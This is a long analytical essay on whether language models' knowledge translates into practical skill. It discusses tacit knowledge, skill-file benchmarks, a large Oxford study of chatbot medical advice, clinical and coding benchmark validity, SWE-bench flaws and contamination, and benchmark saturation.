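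The study is strong evidence that the early papers weren't enough, but weaker evidence that some knowledge can't be expressed, since "a banister rail will do" is an ordinary fact that is easy to write down. Much of what the laboratories lacked was knowledge nobody had written down, often because nobody knew it was important.

Collins thought that all knowledge partly depends on rules that may be impossible to state. His example was the symbol x in algebra, which means the same in chalk as in ink, and on any day of the week. But a capital X may mean something else, and x can stand for different numbers in different equations. As the list of such rules grows, it begins to look like a list of every past use of x, which can't guide anyone in a new case.

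One objection is that science will eventually explain all human abilities in terms of the body and brain. If so, any knowledge that seems impossible to put into words is only knowledge that nobody has worked out yet. Some skills have already been worked out. In 1985, when the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a bread machine, Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. Engineers then built a machine that did the same.

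Collins replies that this argument makes no difference to working scientists. Nobody can yet explain abilities such as language, and there will always be a time when people can do a new experiment without fully understanding it. Collins thus defends the practical importance of tacit knowledge but gives up the claim that it can never be made explicit. An explanation also may not help a learner. A complete account of a cyclist's brain and muscles might let an engineer build a robot that rides a bicycle, but reading it would not teach a child to ride.

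### What corresponds to practice in a language model

The text a language model learns from contains worked solutions, programs and records of people fixing mistakes, as well as stated rules. Learning to predict the next line of a worked solution is a little like rehearsing it, but doesn't always teach the skill. Imitating recorded bandit games taught a small Gemma model to play well, but GPT-3 did badly on new multiplication problems despite training on many worked examples.

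Reinforcement learning with checkable results is closer to what BR did, because the model makes its own attempts and their success or failure changes it. It led a small model to explore more in the bandit game, and in Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 21% to 34%. The models could already produce most of the new answers some of the time, so in ACT's terms that training looks more like strengthening than learning something new.

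Developers can also give an agent written procedures in skill files, which contain instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts or examples. The model normally sees only a file's name and a short description until it decides to open the file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 87 tasks in areas from finance to cybersecurity, using a program to check each result. The files could describe how to do a type of task but couldn't contain the answer to the test task. Adding the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

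Three of the agents also wrote their own skill files before each task and then worked from them. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Success without skill files | Change with supplied files | Change with the model's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues found that sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. In other cases, the file contained false claims written as if they were certain. These explanations are simpler than supposing that the models, like Polanyi's experts, could do more than they could tell.

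The supplied files helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that models learn fewer specialised scientific procedures from their training text, so written ones add more. Without the files, the models did slightly worse on the software tasks (37.6%) than on the science ones (42.0%), so a higher starting score doesn't explain the smaller gain in software.

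The average gain probably overstates what skill files would do in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and people had already picked suitable files for each remaining task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that agents did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. They have designed a test in which agents must choose from a whole library of files, sometimes with memories of earlier successes, but have not yet reported results.

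Skill files have also helped newer models with physical tasks. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), the files raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 52 percentage points, Claude Opus 5's by 20 and Kimi K3's by 19. With the files, all three succeeded on 62–64% of the tasks, so the model that gained the most had been the weakest without them.

An agent with a skill file is in roughly the same position as BR when she had the template in front of her. Using the file doesn't change the model, so the agent has to interpret the instructions each time and can misread them each time. Li and colleagues found that agents often failed even after opening the right file. If practice means that doing a task changes whoever does it, then reinforcement learning counts as practice, unlike reading a skill file.

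### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Philosophers also use "tacit knowledge" in a sense that has little to do with practice. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies meant something between explicit knowledge of a rule or fact and merely behaving as if one followed a rule. A program with a database that contains "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge of that fact. A program that tells cats from dogs might behave as if it followed the rule "pointed ears mean cat" and also the rule "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers alone may not show which one it uses, if either.

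For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it does the rule's work, even though nobody could read the rule off directly. He set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about landmarks:

- The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" do.
- A single internal mechanism must produce the answer for all the inputs that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this condition.
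- Those inputs must share some internal property that sets off the mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition. A network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases needn't share any internal property. Without a shared property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes both.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism, even if those inputs share no identical part.

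Experiments can test whether it does so, and Budding relies on one by Meng and colleagues from 2022. They located a part of a model that seemed to store where the Eiffel Tower is, and changed it so that the model would answer "Rome". The model's answers to differently worded questions about the tower changed too. If it had stored a separate answer for each wording, changing one should not have affected the others. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model uses what the researchers found.

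Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it covers only some models and simple facts. The evidence is also compatible with large gaps in what a model knows. Davies's condition applies to a particular set of inputs, so a model could use a single mechanism to answer every question that names a composer and asks for the work, and still be unable to name the composer when given the work.

Polanyi's tacit knowledge is what a person can't put into words. Davies's is knowledge that an observer can't simply read off from the system, whether or not the system can express it. A model that outputs "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is can have tacit knowledge of that fact in Davies's sense, but not in Polanyi's, because it can state the fact. Knowledge can also be tacit in both senses, as it may be when a native speaker follows a rule of grammar without being able to state it. Budding's argument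 therefore supports the view that models store some facts in a form that guides their answers, but it doesn't show that they have the kind of knowledge that the Glasgow physicists got from working beside their Russian colleague.

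## When a person has to use what a model knows

Collins's laser builders didn't always know which details a visitor needed, and the visitors didn't always know what to ask. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have a similar problem. They know what they feel, and the model may know which illness causes it, but they have to mention the symptoms that matter, and the model has to ask about the ones they leave out. If the model then gives good advice, the person still has to recognise and follow it.

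Suppose someone whose severe headache came on within seconds types "I have a bad headache, could it be stress?" Such a sudden start can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but the person doesn't know that the timing matters and leaves it out. A doctor would ask when the headache started, which would give the patient a cue, much as a friend's question would have for Bob. A model that doesn't ask has to answer without the most important fact. Even if it lists stress, migraine and bleeding as possible causes, the person may settle on stress because that was their first guess.

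### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this handover with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do. Each scenario included some irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would. Four other doctors listed the conditions they would consider in each case, and the researchers combined the four lists.

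Participants imagined they were the patient and answered two questions. The first asked which service they needed: care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The second asked them to name all the conditions relevant to that choice. The researchers marked the second answer correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

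The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model at least once per scenario, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, at most two per person.

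Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, without a participant in between. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

| Model | Right service, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
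| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right service 56.3% of the time. The people using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing a service but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the people with a model named one, nearly half of the control group did. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

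Some of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, so a longer list had a better chance, and a model asked to name every relevant condition probably lists more than the 1.33 that participants named on average. But the researchers scored the control group the same way, so the scoring doesn't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

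Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, as saying that AI "has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That is a fair summary of the results on conditions, but it fits the results on services less well, because the models alone chose the wrong service 44% of the time. Llama 3 alone did not choose the right service significantly more often than its users did.

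### Where the right answer was lost

On average across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with about 95% of the answers the models gave alone. So part of the loss happened before the model gave its advice, when it was working from a participant's messages instead of the full scenario.

A larger loss came afterwards. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, so at least about half of the conversations that mentioned one ended in an answer that didn't. This resembles an application gap in which the model states the fact and the person fails to use it. A relevant condition was already on the participant's screen, whereas the hazards that Basu and colleagues' probe detected were inside Qwen.

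The models usually suggested a right condition alongside wrong ones. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little reason to suggest anything else. One seems to have held back information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

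The models made mistakes of their own. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

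Thirty transcripts are too few to show how much of the loss was due to the participants and how much to the models. The participants also weren't ill. They had every symptom written out in front of them, which should have made reporting easier than it is for a patient, but they had less reason to take care because they received £2.25 each and nobody's health depended on their answers.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

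Testing a model with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. MedQA is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people.

A high exam score on a topic was a poor predictor of how well people would do with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Some topics had few questions (six for tinnitus), so the researchers could have missed a weak relationship. But a strong one seems unlikely, since much of the drop in accuracy happened after the model had mentioned the right condition.

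Simulated patients should be a better test, because the model has to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients made much better use of the models than people did, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right service in 57.3%.

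The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing a service, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. One reason may be that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did, whereas people given the same scenario wrote very different messages.

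### Thirty-nine clinical benchmarks

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between knowledge and practice by comparing scores on different tests. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, they reviewed 39 clinical benchmarks published from 2017 to August 2025. They classed 21 as knowledge tests, most of which use questions from professional exams, 15 as practice tests, which are meant to reproduce clinical work, and 3 as a combination of the two. One practice test, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks that a model must carry out in a simulated hospital records system. Another, HealthBench, scores replies in 5,000 conversations against criteria written by doctors.

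According to the review, leading models score 84–90% on knowledge tests and 45–69% on practice tests. Gong and colleagues describe this as a gap of 39 to 45 points, but the ranges allow any gap from 15 points (84 − 69) to 45 (90 − 45). They get 39 only by subtracting the lowest practice score from the lowest knowledge score (84 − 45).

Their more detailed table makes the gap look smaller still. The best score on MedQA is 78.6%, and the best on a Spanish licensing exam is 69.2%, slightly below the best on MedAgentBench (69.67%). The scores also come from different models (GPT-4 for MedQA and OpenAI's later o3 for HealthBench) and measure different things. A score of 60% on HealthBench means that replies earned 60% of the available points, not that 60% of them were right.

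The tests differ in difficulty too. The lowest practice score, 45.82%, is from DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from medical journals. Practising doctors averaged only 20% on the same cases, so the model's low score is poor evidence that it lacks practical ability. The division between the two categories is also unclear, since the review counts a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam as a practice test.

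Gong and colleagues' most alarming-sounding finding, that models score only 40–50% on safety, is based on a single benchmark. Their table gives an average of 54.7% on that benchmark, and 91.2% for a specialised medical model. They report low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks, and say the methods of 10 of the 39 weren't described well enough to assess. Yet they conclude that the gap is "definitive evidence" against relying on exam scores.

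A study cited in the review is more informative because it compared two ways of presenting cases. Models diagnosed 82% of cases correctly from a written description but only 62.7% when they had to get the information through a conversation. The patients in that study were simulated, though, and in the Oxford study simulated patients did much better than real people. The review points out that current benchmarks test models in isolation, so even a good practice test usually leaves out the person who has to use the advice.

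### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models they tested are now old. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether this would help users. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested later models without users. It compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, which each model had to classify as needing emergency care, other medical care or no professional care. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

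The format of the test affects such results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were right 63.6% of the time in an exam-style format and 70.1% when the messages read like a patient's. An exam-style score may therefore be too low as well as too high.

A chatbot's advice can also depend on what a patient says besides the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which it told patients to seek care within a day or two in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. When the patient's friends or family had played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases was far more likely to change (an odds ratio of 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care. A patient who repeats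 a relative's reassurance might get less urgent advice for the same symptoms.

### When the model asks the questions

Doctors question patients rather than relying on them to know what is relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an outpatient study from the 1970s in which the diagnosis a doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

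A large trial at Google tested whether a model does better if it questions users in the same way. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a symptom checker to users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned 13,917 people, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two versions asked standard medical questions, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. The other two had to keep the conversation going for several turns but could choose their own questions.

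All four versions that led the interview were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. The researchers counted a case as correct if the model's five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported getting from a clinician. Versions with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, instructing the model to find out more before it gave its final answer was enough, even without a doctor's list of questions.

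The basic version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only slightly newer than the models in the Oxford study, and the five versions differed in their instructions. So the better results didn't depend on a more knowledgeable model or on training the users. The improvement is good evidence that the Oxford participants could have got better suggestions from models that asked more questions.

Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than SymptomAI, but they couldn't ask questions. The diagnoses used to judge accuracy are also uncertain, because users reported what a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 users did so. A separate survey of 1,509 people from the general population gave a similar accuracy (72.6%), which makes it less likely that the result holds only for Fitbit users.

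The bigger limitation is that Breda and colleagues scored the model's suggestions, not what users believed or did afterwards. They attribute the drop to 34.5% in the Oxford study largely to the poor information people gave the models. But that figure is for participants' final answers, and the models had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. SymptomAI's 72–78% is closer to that 69%, though the cases and scoring were different. The SymptomAI trial also had no group without a model, so it doesn't show that an interview would help people make better decisions than a web search.

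### When the user is a doctor

In two earlier trials cited by Bean and colleagues, AI alone did better than the doctors who were using it. Radiologists in one trial read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than those who didn't. These trials give little support to the idea that doctors, because they know which symptoms matter, find it easier to give a model the relevant information and are better at judging its advice.

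In a newer approach, the model interviews the patient and a doctor then receives the conversation. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a trial in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to Google's chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses, and sometimes next steps to discuss. Doctors watched the conversations live, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript before the appointment. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half the cases.

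With this arrangement, patients don't have to choose between the suggestions on their own, which is where many of the Oxford participants went wrong. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). But the study took place at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the transcripts improved the doctors' decisions.

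## What knowledge tests predict about practical work

The models in the Oxford study usually scored above 60% on exam questions about its medical topics, but those scores poorly predicted how well people did with the models' help. The exam had low construct validity for that purpose, meaning its scores were weak evidence of what they were used to judge. A driving theory test has high construct validity for judging whether someone knows the road signs, but not for judging whether they can park.

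*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in plain English into a working database query. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

### Why a high score can overstate competence

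A model that scores 95% on a knowledge benchmark about data analysis may do worse as a hospital's data analyst. One reason is that each test question contains a cue that may be missing in practical work. Qwen2.5-72B identified 95% of the flaws in faulty science questions when asked whether each question had a flaw, but only 10.8% when given the question alone.

Tests of practical work often contain cues too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a software library. The prompt specifies how much faster it must be (5,000 times), which features to leave out, and that the program must treat the number 1 and the value "True" as equal. Few customers would think to mention that last detail, so at work the agent would have to find it in the existing code.

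A multiple-choice test also lets a model recognise an answer that it couldn't have produced. A model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two. How much this helps depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are. In the test by West and colleagues, GPT-4 could reliably pick out the right summary only when the others were obviously wrong. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 18.5% used only multiple choice.

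The model may also have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training, since developers train models on vast amounts of public text. Researchers call this contamination, and it is more likely when a benchmark reuses older material, as 38.2% of those in the review did. Reused exams also rely on the assumption behind keystone questions, that a few right answers rule out every likely misunderstanding. And they can be unrepresentative in ways that don't matter for people. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

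### Twenty steps at 95%

Most knowledge tests score one answer at a time, but a job may need many correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of completing twenty steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. If the model catches and repairs half its errors, only 2.5% of steps stay wrong, and the figure is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

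| Steps right at first | Jobs completed without repair | Jobs completed with half the errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

In this calculation, raising the share of correct steps from 95% to 99%, a small difference on a test, more than doubles the number of completed jobs. To complete 90% of jobs without correcting any mistakes, a model would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

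The calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step of every job, whatever happened earlier. That is often false, because errors bunch together in the harder jobs. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in half its jobs and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model completes 82% of the easier jobs and 15% of the harder ones, or about 48% overall instead of 36%. Many errors also do little damage, such as scaling the columns before splitting the data.

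Other departures from independence make success less likely. The 95% comes from separate questions, each with a short prompt. By the fifteenth step of a real task, an agent is working from a long record, and Jiang and colleagues found that agents often acted against information they had already received. Whether a model repairs an error also depends on the kind of error. It will probably notice a typing mistake on a second look, but if it misunderstands the rule about test data, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks. The 36% figure illustrates how a model could do very well on a test and still fail most long jobs, but because of these dependencies it isn't a forecast for any real agent.

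### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Practical benchmarks avoid several of these problems because they score the finished work, but their scores can also mislead. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was the standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. Engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, then writes its own change. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

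*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions over details that didn't matter. One set of tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", although the task description never mentions that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.

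These flaws make scores too low. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would score about 84%.

Contamination makes scores on practical benchmarks too high, because a model can pass a task by writing the fix from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that the software had gained such a setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or descriptions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

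OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so we can't tell how many points contamination added. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken ones. Some of those points could come from weak tests, because human reviewers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests.

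### Whether a project would accept the code

Even sound tests don't check everything that matters to the people who will use the code. In open-source projects, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project. METR (2026), an AI evaluator, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

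Maintainers often disagree, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were over style, but others were because the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

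METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections. But the maintainers ignored whether a change came with its own tests, which helped the models. The human-written changes were also short, at about 17 lines on average, so the result may not hold for larger jobs. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

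The difference may partly explain why METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could then solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. If many of those solutions weren't good enough to merge, developers would have had to spend time correcting them.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for correctness, style, good tests and staying within the scope of the task.

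Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and puts more weight on requirements that aren't stated in the request. For instance, a reported bug may also exist in a similar piece of code, and a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
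| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

Even the best of these scores on version 2.0 is far below the 80% that older models reached on SWE-bench Verified, but the developers chose hard tasks on purpose. A change can also earn part of the points, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge that share of the changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what the benchmark rewards. But it doesn't seem to have favoured its own model, since SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

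### Scores that rise together

A knowledge test might be useless for judging how much work a model can do and still be a good way to choose between models, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too low can still be used to find out which of two people is heavier.

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

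In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for a common factor behind benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. A single sum accounted for about half of it. GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, had the largest weight (0.30), and SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, so models that score high on this factor tend to do well on both. The remaining variation was mostly noise, but there was also a much weaker factor for models that were good at agentic tasks but worse at mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most strongly.

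Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared eight benchmarks using data on models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that all 28 correlations between them were positive. Almost any test would rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Similarly, height is a good guide to vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen, because the older ones are taller and know more words, but it's not much use for comparing ten-year-olds.

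Agreement can be much weaker among recent models, which are the ones people usually choose between. *AgentVQA* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.59 between GPQA Diamond and its own test of the visual skills agents need. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the visual test but fifth on GPQA Diamond. The visual test's spatial planning questions ranked 12 models in almost the same order as an interactive test of related skills (0.895), so similarity between the tests seems to matter a great deal. *APTBench* (2025) compared agent benchmarks with general ones such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, and found mostly weak, negative correlations. Developers may have put their effort into either agent skills or general knowledge, and knowledge itself probably didn't make the models worse agents.

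Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got better predictions by choosing the questions carefully. They used 19 benchmarks that don't involve agents and are cheap to run, such as GPQA and MMLU, and four agent benchmarks that are expensive to run. For each of 14 models, they used the other 13 to find the 100 non-agent questions that best predicted scores on an agent benchmark, then predicted the score of the model they had left out. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the rank correlation was 0.81. The method picked the better of two models about 84% of the time.

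That is impressive for a test costing less than 1% as much, but it worked because Song and colleagues already had the other models' practical scores. A knowledge score alone can't be converted into a practical one. A test can also predict a skill without measuring it. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 were about images, although the programming tasks contain only text. The image questions were useful because they separated strong models from weaker ones. If a developer trained a model on visual puzzles, its predicted programming score would rise, but its programming might not improve.

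Epoch AI suggests two reasons why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. If the abilities are separate, a knowledge score predicts practical skill only while developers keep improving both. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for this second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models at the time weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

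### When a test can no longer rank models

A knowledge test loses even this use when the best models all score close to the maximum. Several have scored above 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers no longer report MMLU scores for models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Differences between scores near the maximum may come from chance, flawed questions or contamination. On a 500-question test, two equally good models that each get about 90% right can easily differ by two points by chance.

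Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart. They measure this by comparing the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance might produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, SE is the standard error of the difference between them, and S is the saturation index, which runs from 0 (the models are easy to tell apart) to 1 (they can't be told apart). Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. If the standard error is 4 points, R is 0.5 and S is about 0.78, which they class as high.

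By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, while keeping the questions secret made little difference. But the count depends on their unusual way of calculating the standard error, which uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. With 10,000 questions, that gives the 4 points in the example. The ordinary formula gives 0.4 points, which makes S practically zero. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The order from most to least saturated barely changed, so their comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

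Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows how saturation can hide differences between models. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, seven models scored between 81.5% and 92.8%, with SWE-2 first, about three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 4, the same models scored between 7.6% and 57.9%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, and SWE-2 got 27.3%, less than half as much. Someone who used the version 2.1 results to choose a model for harder work would have picked the wrong one.

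### Scores that are too low

Knowledge tests can also underestimate how well a model would do at work. Most don't let it look anything up or run a program. The small models that did badly on SimpleQA had no search engine, and a model that makes mistakes with long multiplications can write a line of code to do them. Time to reason also matters. When gpt-oss-20b had to choose a move without reasoning first, its choices fitted its estimated beliefs and values less well.

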